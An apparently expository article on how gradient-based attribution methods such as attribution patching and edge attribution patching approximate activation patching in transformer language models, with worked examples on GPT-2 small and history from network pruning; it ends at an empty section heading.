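# How gradient-based attribution relates to activation patching in transformers

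## What activation patching measures

Activation patching is a method from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internal parts. A researcher takes one internal value from a run of the model on one prompt, inserts it into a run on a second prompt, and records how much the output changes. If the output changes a lot, that part of the model matters for whatever distinguishes the two prompts. Causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation are other names for the same procedure, with small differences in usage. Rerunning the model makes the result exact but slow to obtain. Gradient-based attribution methods estimate that result, or something close to it, from a few passes through the network.

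### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) as input and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The model keeps one vector per token position, which starts as an embedding of the token, and each layer adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Layers can affect later layers only through it.

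Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. The head compares a position's query with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights that sum to one. The head averages the values using those weights and adds a linear transformation of the result to the residual stream. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately. They apply a linear map, then a nonlinear function to each resulting number, then a second linear map back to the dimension of the residual stream. Each intermediate number is a neuron, and a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

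*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a model's computation as a graph. The nodes are terms in the computation, such as heads or neurons, and the edges are the interactions between them. The researcher chooses how fine to make the graph, and can use one node per layer or one node for every neuron at every token position. Here, "component" means any node whose activation a researcher can replace.

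A forward pass computes the layers in order and ends in a number M that the researcher reads from the output. The gradient of M with respect to an activation a, written ∇M(a), has one entry for each number in a, giving the rate at which M changes when that number changes slightly. A backward pass computes gradients by starting from M and applying the chain rule layer by layer towards the input. Because it reuses intermediate results, one backward pass yields the gradient for every activation in the model and takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes. The gradient describes the effect of very small changes only, whereas a patch usually makes a large one.

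### One patch, step by step

Wang and colleagues worked with a task named indirect object identification. A sentence introduces two people, mentions one of them again as the giver of something, and breaks off where the receiver's name belongs. GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, prefers the correct name in 99.3% of cases, and its logit for that name exceeds the logit for the other by 3.56 on average. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use the following pair of prompts:

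- Clean prompt: "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to"
- Corrupted prompt: "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Ashley gave a drink to"

The clean prompt has one sensible answer, Jessica. The corrupted prompt repeats no name, so Michael is an equally sensible answer. A natural metric M is the logit of "Jessica" minus the logit of "Michael". The single component we patch could be the output of one attention head at the final token.

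1. Run the model on the clean prompt, store its activations and read M. The head's output in this run is a.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store its activations too. The head's output in this run is a′.
3. Run the model on the clean prompt again, but overwrite a with a′ when the computation reaches the head. Everything after the head is computed afresh from the altered value.
4. Read M from this patched run and subtract its value in the clean run.

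The difference between the two activations is the patch direction, δ = a′ − a, and the exact effect of the patch is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

Here M(a) is the metric as a function of this one activation, with everything upstream held at its value in the run that receives the patch. If M is 3.5 on the clean run and 2.0 on the patched run, then Δ = −1.5. Replacing the head's clean output with its output when Ashley is the giver would therefore lower the logit difference by 1.5.

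Δ depends on which two prompts are compared. In this example the prompts are identical up to the second mention of a name, and a head attends only to its own position and earlier ones, so every component at those earlier positions has the same activation in both runs. These components therefore have δ = 0 and Δ = exactly 0, however much the model's output depends on "Jessica" in the first clause. Δ also includes a component's effects through every route to the output, including the changes it causes in later components. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name to the output only after a researcher has knocked out the heads that normally do so. When later components compensate in this way, Δ is smaller than the patched component's ordinary contribution.

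A single prompt pair rarely provides enough evidence for a conclusion, so researchers average the effect over many pairs. Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution as the absolute value of its average effect. A head that helps on half the prompts and hurts by the same amount on the other half therefore scores near zero.

### What goes in place of the activation

Instead of the activation from a matched prompt, a researcher can insert the component's average activation μ over some set of prompts, or a vector of zeros. Both count as patches in the same notation.

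| Replacement | a′ | δ | What the patch removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another prompt's activation | the activation in the corrupted run | a′ − a | what differs between the two prompts |
| Mean | μ | μ − a | what varies across the reference prompts |
| Zero | 0 | −a | the component's whole output |

Zero is an arbitrary replacement for a component's output. Wang and colleagues point out that later parts of the model may rely on the component's average output as a constant offset, so setting it to zero could do damage unrelated to the task. Zero replacement also gave noisy results in their experiments. They used means instead. An average over ordinary indirect-object sentences would still carry the information that a name occurs twice, which the model needs for the task, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but remove the repetition.

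The choice between zero and the mean matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two by disabling the 1% of units most responsive to a given grammatical phenomenon, once with zeros and once with means, and correlating the resulting drops in accuracy. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 for the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose average activations are very close to zero. GPT-2, which is used in much of the classic circuit work, has averages that are often well away from zero, and its correlation was 0.541. The zero case also matters for gradient methods because gradient times input, one of the oldest, implies a zero baseline.

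With a matched prompt, the researcher's choice of what to change determines what the patch traces. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the options for this task. Replacing the second "Michael" with a new name, as in the pair above, traces the fact that a name repeats. Replacing it with "Jessica" would trace which of the two people is the receiver, and changing every name would trace nearly everything the task involves. The choice also affects which heads the method finds. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found at most one of GPT-2 small's three "name mover" heads, which copy the answer to the output, when they corrupted only the second mention of the giver. When they corrupted the first clause instead, almost every variant of the method found all three.

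An older method creates the corrupted run without a second prompt, by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key tokens. Zhang and Nanda advise against it when a matched prompt is available, because such noise never occurs in training and disrupts more than the information of interest. On clean prompts, the name movers place an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Swapping one name for the other preserves this pattern with the names exchanged, while adding noise splits the attention between them at 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean values of the heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. This recovered the full logit difference after a name swap (1.04 on a scale where 1 is the clean run) and 0.49 after noise.

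### Noising and denoising

The walkthrough above put a corrupted value into a clean run, which is called noising. Denoising puts a clean value into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. In both cases, a is the activation in the run that receives the patch, so a is clean and a′ is corrupted under noising, and the reverse is true under denoising.

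Reversing the patch reverses the sign of δ but does not simply reverse the sign of Δ, because the rest of the model is in a different state. The components that appear to matter can therefore differ between the two directions. Both directions are common; Wang and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues mainly used noising, while Zhang and Nanda mainly used denoising.

### Reading the output as one number

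Write z for a logit and p for a probability. The logit difference in the example is z(Jessica) − z(Michael). The log probability of the correct answer is

log p(Jessica) = z(Jessica) − log Σ exp z(v),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. That second term cancels when one log probability is subtracted from another, so the logit difference equals log p(Jessica) − log p(Michael).

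Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. The residual stream is a sum and the logits are a nearly linear function of it, so a component that writes a fixed amount in favour of one name adds about the same amount to M whatever the other components do. A component that raises the logits of all names equally leaves M unchanged, which is useful for studying which name the model picks. In denoising, however, the metric can mislead. If the corrupted run strongly favours the wrong name, a patch that only scrambles the output brings the two names' logits closer together, which looks like an improvement. Checking the two logits separately reveals when this has happened.

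Log probability needs no second answer to compare against. Kramár and colleagues used the negative log probability of the clean answer as their metric partly for this reason, noting that the rival token "may not be meaningful" when a sentence has several plausible endings. But once the model is nearly certain, further support for the right answer barely changes the log probability. The metric also doesn't distinguish components that favour one name from those that favour names in general.

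A worse defect of plain probability is that it cannot fall below zero, so it can miss heads that work against the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda found this with head 11.10 in GPT-2 small. Restoring this head's clean output should lower the score, but the correct name already had an average probability of only 0.03 in their corrupted runs, so patching could lower that average by at most 0.03. The head scored −0.022, just short of the detection threshold of about −0.027, but it was detected when they used the logit difference, which has no lower bound.

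KL divergence compares the whole output distribution with that of the clean run:

D(P_clean ‖ P) = Σ P_clean(v) log [P_clean(v) / P(v)].

Divergence from the clean output reflects any change in that output, including changes to tokens that the researcher did not think to look at. Some of those changes will have nothing to do with the task. Under noising, the divergence also doesn't show the sign of an effect. The unpatched run has zero divergence from itself, so a patch can only raise the divergence, whether the patched component helps or hurts the correct answer.

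### The cost of patching everything

An exhaustive sweep takes one forward pass per component per prompt pair, on top of the two runs that store the activations. This takes little compute for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The same model has 36,864 MLP neurons, and treating each neuron at each of the example's 15 input tokens (including a start-of-text marker) as a separate component raises the count to about 553,000. Kramár and colleagues report 2.7 billion neuron positions for Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. At a thousand forward passes a second, an optimistic rate for a model of that size, one prompt pair would take a month. A dataset of 120 pairs of that length, as many as in Kramár and colleagues' reduced indirect-object dataset, would take ten years.

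Researchers can simply patch whole layers on short prompts. They need an approximation for fine-grained components, long prompts and large sets of examples, and this need has persisted as interpretability work has moved to larger models. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, work with models of up to 32 billion parameters and tens of thousands of components per layer, where the compute required for exact patching still grows in proportion to the number of components and the number of prompts. Attribution patching, the gradient-based estimate of Δ, takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair for all the components together. Kramár and colleagues rank every component by this estimate, then patch the top-ranked ones exactly.

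## Gradient times input and attribution patching as first-order estimates

Attribution patching replaces the patched run with a straight-line extrapolation from the unpatched one. The exact effect, Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a), compares the metric at two values of one activation. If M is smooth, a Taylor expansion expresses the second value through the derivatives of M at the first:

M(a + δ) = M(a) + δ·∇M(a) + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms.

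The term δ·∇M(a) is a dot product: multiply each entry of δ by the matching entry of the gradient, then add up the products. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and δᵀHδ is the curvature of M along the patch direction. Subtracting M(a) from both sides and dropping everything after the gradient term leaves

Δ ≈ δ·∇M(a) = (a′ − a)·∇M(a).

The attribution patching score, δ · ∇M(a), is a first-order estimate of how much the metric M changes when the activation a is replaced with a′, where δ = a′ − a. If a head's output had only two entries, with δ = (0.5, −1) and ∇M(a) = (2, 3), the score would be 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 3 = −2. The estimate is exact when M changes linearly between a and a′. Otherwise, its error is the sum of the higher-order terms dropped from the Taylor expansion.

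### One backward pass for all components

For the pair of prompts about Michael and Jessica, the procedure under noising is:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every activation a′.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, store every activation a, and compute M.
3. Run one backward pass from M through the clean run and store the gradient for every activation.
4. For each component, subtract a from a′, multiply by the gradient entry by entry, and sum.

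Only the last step takes more computation as the number of components grows, and it doesn't require running the model. One backward pass is enough because every patch starts from the same unpatched run, so all the estimates need derivatives at the same point. Each gradient also includes effects that pass through later components, so the score estimates the total effect that activation patching measures, not just the component's direct contribution to the output.

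Attribution patching takes about as much compute as four forward passes per prompt pair, counting the backward pass as two. Nanda, who proposed the method in the blog post *Attribution Patching*, compares this with activation patching in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Activation patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times as much compute.

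Because the formula is a sum, scores within a layer add up. A head's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position, and an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. But adding scores across layers does not estimate the effect of a joint patch. The score of a head in layer 7 includes any effect that passes through a head in layer 8, whereas patching both heads would overwrite the layer 8 head's output.

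The backward pass has to go through the run that receives the patch. Kramár and colleagues use noising and take gradients on the clean run, while Nanda mainly describes denoising and takes them on the corrupted run. Estimating both noising and denoising effects requires a second backward pass because the two runs have different gradients.

### The zero baseline

Under zero ablation, the replacement of an activation with zeros, δ = −a and the same formula becomes

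Δ ≈ −a·∇M(a).

Gradient times input is the product a·∇M(a). Its negative is the first-order estimate of the change in M when the activation a is set to zero. Gradient times input and attribution patching therefore use the same formula, each with a different baseline (the value that replaces a). Using the mean activation μ as the baseline gives a third version, (μ − a)·∇M(a).

Gradient times input and attribution patching give the same score, apart from the sign, when the component's activation in the corrupted run is zero. This is common for neurons with a ReLU nonlinearity, which outputs zero for every negative input. In other cases the two methods can rank components in opposite orders. Suppose one component has an activation of 10 in both runs, another goes from 1 in the clean run to −1 in the corrupted run, and both have a gradient of 1. Gradient times input scores them 10 and 1, while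 attribution patching scores them 0 and −2. The 0 is exact, because replacing an activation with an identical one changes nothing.

A one-dimensional function shows how the baseline and the starting point each affect the estimate. Let M(a) = a², whose gradient is 2a.

| Patch | δ | Gradient at the start | First-order estimate | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 → 1 | −2 | 6 | −12 | −8 |
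| 1 → 0 | −1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 → 0 | −3 | 6 | −18 | −9 |

The first two rows compare the same pair of activations in opposite directions. The exact effects differ only in sign, but the estimates are 4 and −12. The curve gets steeper between 1 and 3, so the gradient at 1 underestimates the size of the change and the gradient at 3 overestimates it. In every row the exact effect exceeds the estimate by δ². This is the curvature term ½ δᵀHδ, because the function's second derivative is 2 everywhere. Averaging the gradients at 1 and 3 gives 4, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives the exact effect of 8. Integrated gradients builds on this idea by averaging over many points.

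At a = 1, gradient times input is 2, but removing a lowers M by only 1. The baseline can also change the sign. From the same activation, replacing a with 3 raises M and replacing it with 0 lowers M, and the estimates of 4 and −2 have the correct signs. Using the zero-baseline score to predict the effect of replacing a with 3 would give the wrong direction, and a better approximation of zero ablation would not fix this.

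### Activation times gradient in recent papers

Some recent papers blur this distinction. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the first-order estimate to the connections between components. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) and *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), Zhao, He and colleagues write the EAP score as an activation times its gradient, without the difference term. They cite Nanda, whose formula includes it.

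Without the difference term, the formula no longer uses the second prompt, and it estimates the effect of deleting a signal rather than swapping it for its corrupted version. In the Michael and Jessica pair, attribution patching, like activation patching, gives a score of zero to every component at the positions before the prompts diverge. Activation times gradient generally gives these components non-zero scores, so its ranking can include many that respond to features the prompts share, such as their grammar.

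The error doesn't affect either paper's results, because both use EAP with integrated gradients, which keeps the difference. But it could mislead someone who implemented the simpler formula for comparison. Switching from that formula to the integrated version would both change the baseline and average the gradient, so either change could explain an improvement.

### From pruning to patching

Pruning researchers derived the formula years before anyone applied it to activation patching. Pruning removes parts of a trained network to make it smaller and faster while damaging its performance as little as possible. Testing each removal separately takes a lot of compute, as exhaustive patching does, because every test requires running the network again.

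In *PerforatedCNNs*, Figurnov, Ibraimova and colleagues (2015) sped up convolutional networks by computing a layer's output at only some spatial positions and filling each gap with the nearest computed value. To decide which positions to skip, they estimated how much the loss would change if an output V became V′, using the gradient times V′ − V, summed over the outputs. They then set V′ to zero, which gives the magnitude of gradient times activation. This zero baseline doesn't match their actual intervention, which fills the gap with a neighbouring value.

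Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, independently derived the same score for removing whole feature maps, each of which is one filter's output across an image. For a single activation h, they gave the estimate's error as h²/2 times the second derivative of the loss at some point between 0 and h. They dropped this term mainly because it takes a lot of computation, adding that the widely used ReLU nonlinearity encourages a smaller second-order term. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) later applied their criterion to interpretability, using it to look for circuits in image networks.

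In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) derived the formula for attention heads in transformers. They multiplied each head's output by a mask variable ξ, which is 1 in the ordinary model and 0 when the head is removed, and differentiated the loss with respect to ξ. By the chain rule, this derivative is the head's output times the gradient with respect to that output. They removed the lowest-scoring heads first and could prune up to 20% of the heads in a translation model, and up to 40% in the language model BERT, with no noticeable loss of performance.

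Michel and colleagues also tried ordering the heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone. The gradient score was faster and gave better results. This is weak evidence about how accurately the score estimates the effect of removing a head, because the measured effects were changes in translation quality or classification accuracy rather than in the loss. Pruning also removes many heads at once, and neither ordering accounts for how those removals interact.

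The mask derivation works for any replacement. Let α blend the two activations:

a(α) = αa + (1 − α)a′.

At α = 1 the model is unpatched, and at α = 0 the patch is complete. The derivative at the unpatched end is

dM/dα = (a − a′)·∇M(a) = −δ·∇M(a).

The minus sign appears because patching lowers α from 1 to 0. Attribution patching measures how quickly M starts to change as α falls from 1, and assumes that this rate stays constant. Setting a′ = 0 gives the mask that Michel and colleagues used.

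Some methods learn the mask by gradient descent. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) starts from a mask that blends every component equally and updates one score per component. The paper shows that the gradient in the first step is the same product of activation difference and gradient, up to a scale and an offset shared by all components. However, the method computes this gradient with every component already partly blended, whereas attribution patching uses a run with no blending. As the a² example shows, moving the expansion point in this way can change the estimate considerably.

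Separate research on input attribution studied which parts of a network's input determine its output. Arora and colleagues credit Shrikumar and colleagues with introducing gradient times input for this purpose in 2017. The calculation is the same as in the pruning papers, except that the components are input features.

Nanda's post describes a project he did in February and March 2022 while working at the AI company Anthropic. He started from activation patching, and wrote that he had not come across earlier work that used gradients to approximate the small counterfactual changes it makes. Kramár and colleagues later cited Figurnov, Molchanov and Nanda together for the first-order expansion. Nanda's contribution was to take the replacement activation from a matched prompt and use the result to search for circuits. He proposed the method as a way to generate hypotheses for more rigorous methods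 to test, partly because he found in his own experiments that the estimate was poor for large patches, such as a whole residual stream.

The post also includes a zero-baseline score, which Nanda calls attention attribution. It multiplies each attention weight in a single run by its gradient, which approximates the effect of setting that weight to zero. The score needs no corrupted prompt, so a researcher can apply it to any text where a head does something interesting. But without a matched prompt, the score doesn't cancel out processing that both prompts would have shared. Nanda notes that on the indirect-object task, it seems to pick up connections that help the model predict that a name comes next, as well as those that help it choose the right name.

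### Absolute values and averages

Researchers usually want one score per component for a whole dataset, and that score depends on whether they take the absolute value before or after averaging. Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, but when they estimate it with gradients, they average the absolute values from each prompt pair.

Suppose a component's exact effects on two prompt pairs are +1.0 and −0.4, which average to a contribution of 0.3. If the gradient estimates are +0.7 and −0.7, their average is zero and the component drops out of the ranking. Averaging their absolute values gives 0.7, which overstates the contribution but keeps the component near the top of the ranking, where an exact patch can correct its score. Underestimates are therefore worse than overestimates when the estimates decide what to patch, because an underestimated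 component may never be measured, while an overestimated one only leads to an unnecessary measurement.

Averaging absolute values has drawbacks too. By the triangle inequality, the result is never smaller than the absolute value of the average, and it can be large for a component whose effects cancel out completely. It also loses the sign, so it can rank harmful heads as highly as useful ones. Michel and colleagues called the absolute value "crucial" for stopping examples from cancelling one another. But when they removed each of the 96 encoder self-attention heads in their translation model, only eight removals made a statistically significant difference, and four of those improved the translations.

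Pruning provides another reason to use absolute values. At the end of training, the average gradient of the loss is close to zero, so the average of y = activation × gradient is too. Optimal Brain Damage, an older pruning method, therefore treats the first-order term as zero and uses second derivatives instead. Molchanov and colleagues pointed out that y still varies from example to example. If y follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average of |y| is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. The absolute score then measures how strongly the loss depends on the activation for individual examples, even though these dependencies cancel over the dataset. In their implementation, Optimal Brain Damage also took 30 times as long to estimate importance.

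The order of summing and taking absolute values also matters within a component. Figurnov and colleagues took the absolute value for each channel at an image position and then added the results, which estimates the total size of the effects of removing each channel separately. Estimating the effect of replacing a whole vector requires computing the dot product before taking the absolute value, so that contributions with opposite signs can cancel as they would in the patch.

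### Why KL divergence gives zero everywhere

With KL divergence from the clean output as the metric, every individual estimate is zero, so taking absolute values doesn't help. The divergence D(P_clean ‖ P) is at its minimum on the unpatched clean run, and the gradient of a smooth function vanishes at a minimum. The derivative with respect to each logit makes this explicit:

∂D/∂z(v) = P(v) − P_clean(v).

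On the clean run, this derivative is zero for every token v. The backward pass multiplies these zeros by further derivatives on its way to the earlier layers, so the gradient is zero for every activation in the model. Any ranking of components by these scores would reflect only rounding error.

The exact effects are not zero. For small changes in the logits, the divergence is approximately half the variance of those changes under P_clean, which is a second-order quantity. Similarly, the function a² has zero gradient at a = 0, but a patch from 0 to 3 raises it by 9.

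*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), which applies the first-order estimate to edges, avoids the problem by using a task-specific metric instead of KL divergence. The logit difference has no minimum at the clean run. The negative log probability of the clean answer also works, because its derivatives with respect to the logits are all zero only if the model is completely certain of that answer.

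Researchers who want to keep KL divergence can compute gradients away from the clean run. Under denoising, the backward pass goes through the corrupted run, where the output normally differs from P_clean, so the gradient is generally non-zero. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a variant of EAP that instead averages the gradient of the divergence along a path between the two runs. This lets researchers rank edges by the quantity they often use to judge the finished circuit.

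## Scoring edges instead of components

A component's attribution patching score adds up its effects through every later component that reads its output. The score can show that a head matters without showing which later components use the head's output. Researchers trying to reconstruct a model's algorithm need to know both, so many of them score edges. An edge is one component's contribution to another component's input through the residual stream.

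### Patching one edge

Let a_u be the vector that component u adds to the residual stream at some token position, and let x_v be the stream at that position when a later component v reads it. Because the stream is a running sum,

x_v = Σ a_u,

where the sum runs over the token embedding and every component before v.

Under noising, patching the edge from u to v changes only the copy of the stream that v reads, from x_v to x_v + δ_u, where δ_u = a′_u − a_u. Every other reader of the stream still receives u's clean output. The model then computes v's new output and everything that depends on it. The exact effect of the edge is

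Δ(u→v) = M(x_v + δ_u) − M(x_v),

where M(x_v) is the metric as a function of v's input alone. Components between u and v keep their clean values, as in the definition that Kramár and colleagues use, so u's corrupted output cannot reach v by way of a third component. The model's output also counts as a receiver. The edge from u to the output carries u's direct effect on the logits.

### Path patching

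Wang and colleagues introduced a close relative of this procedure, path patching, to trace the indirect-object circuit backwards from the logits. It measures how a sender head affects a receiver, such as another head's query:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output corrupted and all other heads' outputs frozen at their clean values. Store the value that the receiver would take in this run.
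3. Run the clean prompt once more, replace only the receiver's value with the stored one, and read M.

Patching any of the three name movers sharply lowered the logit difference when the logits were the receiver. When the name movers' queries were the receiver, the method identified four earlier heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name.

Step 2 of path patching freezes the heads but recomputes the MLPs and layer normalisations. If the sender affects the receiver through an MLP, path patching therefore counts that effect as direct, whereas an edge patch excludes it.

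Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. They illustrate it with a network that has two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a residual stream:

output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input x appears four times, once for each path through the network. Replacing one occurrence with the corrupted input patches one path. For example, corrupting only the x inside f₀ in the term f₁(f₀(x) + x) patches the edge from f₀ to f₁. In a larger network, an edge patch corrupts every path that uses the edge.

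Paths can express hypotheses that a list of important components cannot, such as that f₀ and f₁ both affect the output but f₁ ignores what f₀ writes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested hypotheses of this kind on induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. These heads continue a repeated sequence by finding the current token's earlier occurrence and copying the token that followed it. The first hypothesis, that the heads' value inputs depend only on the embedding of the token to be copied, explained 64.1% of the heads' effect on the loss. Adding the paths that carry the same token through the first-layer heads raised this to 86.2%.

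### ACDC

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) automated the search for important edges with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). ACDC starts with the full graph and works from the output towards the input. At each component, it corrupts the incoming edges one at a time and measures how much each corruption increases the KL divergence from the full model's output. ACDC leaves the edge corrupted for the rest of the search if the increase is below a threshold τ, and restores it otherwise. The edges that remain clean at the end form the circuit.

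One test case for ACDC was the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

ACDC tests each edge in a partly corrupted model, so the effect it measures generally differs from Δ(u→v). Suppose two edges carry the same information and either one is enough. Each has an exact effect near zero in the clean model, so a ranking by Δ(u→v) would discard both. ACDC would discard the first one it tested and keep the second, because removing the second would now change the output. The order of testing determines which edge survives, and Conmy and colleagues found one case where the order changed their results.

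### Deriving the EAP score

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces Δ(u→v) with its first-order estimate:

EAP(u→v) = δ_u · g_v, where g_v = ∇M(x_v).

Here g_v is the gradient with respect to v's own copy of the stream, so it covers only effects that pass through v. By the chain rule,

g_v = J_vᵀ ∇M(a_v),

where J_v is the Jacobian of v, the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to its input. The factor ∇M(a_v) includes every later effect of v's output, and J_v determines how v's output responds to a change in its input.

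Two similar-looking gradients would give the wrong score. The gradient with respect to the residual stream where v reads it also includes routes that bypass v, because a change to the stream reaches every later component. The gradient at v's output leaves out J_v, so it could give a high score to an edge whose signal has no effect on v's output. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026), which adapts EAP to graph neural networks, describes the score using the gradient at v's output.

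One backward pass is enough for all edges. The stream adds u's contribution to x_v unchanged, so the derivative of M with respect to that contribution equals the derivative with respect to x_v, and all edges into v share the gradient g_v. Nanda pointed out that splitting the stream into its components' outputs gives an attribution for every pair of components. Syed, Rager and Conmy later turned this into a method for finding circuits, which they named EAP in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. They score every edge and keep the k with the largest absolute scores.

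The three passes through the model give δ_u for every sender and g_v for every receiver. Scoring the edges then takes one dot product per edge at each token position, and the number of edges grows with the square of the number of components. Kramár and colleagues calculate that in the language model Pythia 2.8B, these dot products take more computation than obtaining the vectors, even with each MLP layer as a single component. Treating individual neurons as components also makes storage a problem. For a model with L layers and four neurons per residual-stream dimension in each layer, their formula implies that storing one score per pair of neurons would take L − 1 times as much space as the MLP weights.

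### Queries, keys, values and layer normalisation

EAP treats an attention head's query, key and value inputs as separate receivers, each with its own gradient. Wang and colleagues traced the effect of four heads to the name movers' queries, which means the four heads influence where the name movers attend rather than what they copy. A single edge per pair of heads would not show this distinction.

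Most of a model's edges end at the separate query, key and value inputs of its attention heads. GPT-2 small has 157 senders (the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLP layers). Connecting each one to every later query, key, value and MLP input and to the output gives 32,491 edges, of which 31,320 end at an attention head.

Layer normalisation complicates the definition of x_v. Before the stream enters each layer, GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by a measure of their spread. The divisor depends on the whole stream, so after normalisation u's contribution is no longer a separate term in a sum. Treating the normalisation as part of v solves this, with x_v defined as the stream before normalisation and g_v including the normalisation's derivative. An edge patch then changes the divisor as well as the vector being divided. Some researchers instead freeze the divisor at its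 clean value, which makes the normalisation linear but changes the model whose gradient they compute.

### Two identities

EAP scores add up to component scores in two ways.

**Outgoing edges.** The signed scores of all edges that leave u, including its edge to the output, sum to u's attribution patching score. The stream sends a copy of a_u to each later reader, and M depends on a_u only through those copies. When a computation copies a variable, the chain rule adds the gradients from the copies:

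∇M(a_u) = Σ_v g_v.

Taking the dot product of both sides with δ_u gives

δ_u · ∇M(a_u) = Σ_v δ_u · g_v = Σ_v EAP(u→v).

The sum has to include the query, key and value inputs of every later head separately.

**Incoming edges.** The signed scores of all edges that enter v sum to the attribution patching score of v's input. The stream is a sum in both runs, so the changes in its terms add up to the change in the total, Σ_u δ_u = x′_v − x_v. Therefore

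Σ_u EAP(u→v) = (Σ_u δ_u) · g_v = (x′_v − x_v) · g_v.

For an attention head, this holds for each of the query, key and value inputs. The embedding has to count as a sender because its contribution to the residual stream may also differ between the runs.

Both identities still hold after averaging over prompt pairs. They also hold with a frozen normalisation divisor, provided that the component and edge scores come from the same backward pass. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses "edge attribution patching with integrated gradients" for scores assigned to whole components. By the first identity, such a score corresponds to the sum of the scores of the component's outgoing edges.

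### A component's input and output scores

It would be convenient if the score entering a component equalled the score leaving it, like current in a wire. The incoming edges of v sum to its input score, and the outgoing edges sum to its output score, (a′_v − a_v) · ∇M(a_v). Write f for the function that v computes, so that a_v = f(x_v). The output score minus the input score is

[f(x′_v) − f(x_v) − J_v(x′_v − x_v)] · ∇M(a_v).

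The bracket is the error from treating v as linear, so it is zero when v is linear and generally non-zero otherwise. The exact effects have no such gap, because replacing v's entire input with its corrupted value makes v produce its corrupted output. Any difference between the two scores therefore comes from the approximation, and comparing them requires no further passes through the model.

A neuron's output score can be nonzero even when its input score is zero. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives −1 in the clean run and 2 in the corrupted run, so its output goes from 0 to 2. Its output score is twice the gradient at its output. But ReLU is flat at −1, so the neuron's input score is zero, as is the score of every edge into it. A method that keeps the highest-scoring edges could therefore keep several edges out of this neuron and none into it.

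Ranking edges independently can leave such loose ends for other reasons too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses ACDC instead of EAP partly because the top k edges may not form a connected circuit. It finds that, in models above 160 million parameters, circuits from the integrated-gradients variant of EAP recover only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. He et al. keep EAP-style scores but add a complete path from input to output for each high-scoring edge, which guarantees a connected circuit.

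### Why exact edge effects do not add up

Patching all of u's outgoing edges at once is the same as patching u. Patching them one at a time and adding the effects generally gives a different total, and the difference is the interaction between the edges. The same goes for the edges entering v.

Two small examples show this. In the first, u sends its output a to both the query and the key of a head, and M is the product of the query and key, so M = a². Patching u changes a from 1 to 3. In the second, v squares its input, which starts at 1, and M is v's output. Two senders each add 1 to v's input.

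| Example | Score | Edge 1 | Edge 2 | Sum | Both edges patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two edges leaving u | Estimate | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Two edges leaving u | Exact | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Two edges entering v | Estimate | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Two edges entering v | Exact | 3 | 3 | 6 | 8 |

In the first example, both edge estimates are exact, because M is linear in the query when the key is fixed and vice versa. The component estimate is still wrong by 4, entirely because of the interaction, so accurate edge scores don't guarantee an accurate component score. In the second example, the edge estimates are also wrong, because each edge passes through the square.

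### Absolute values

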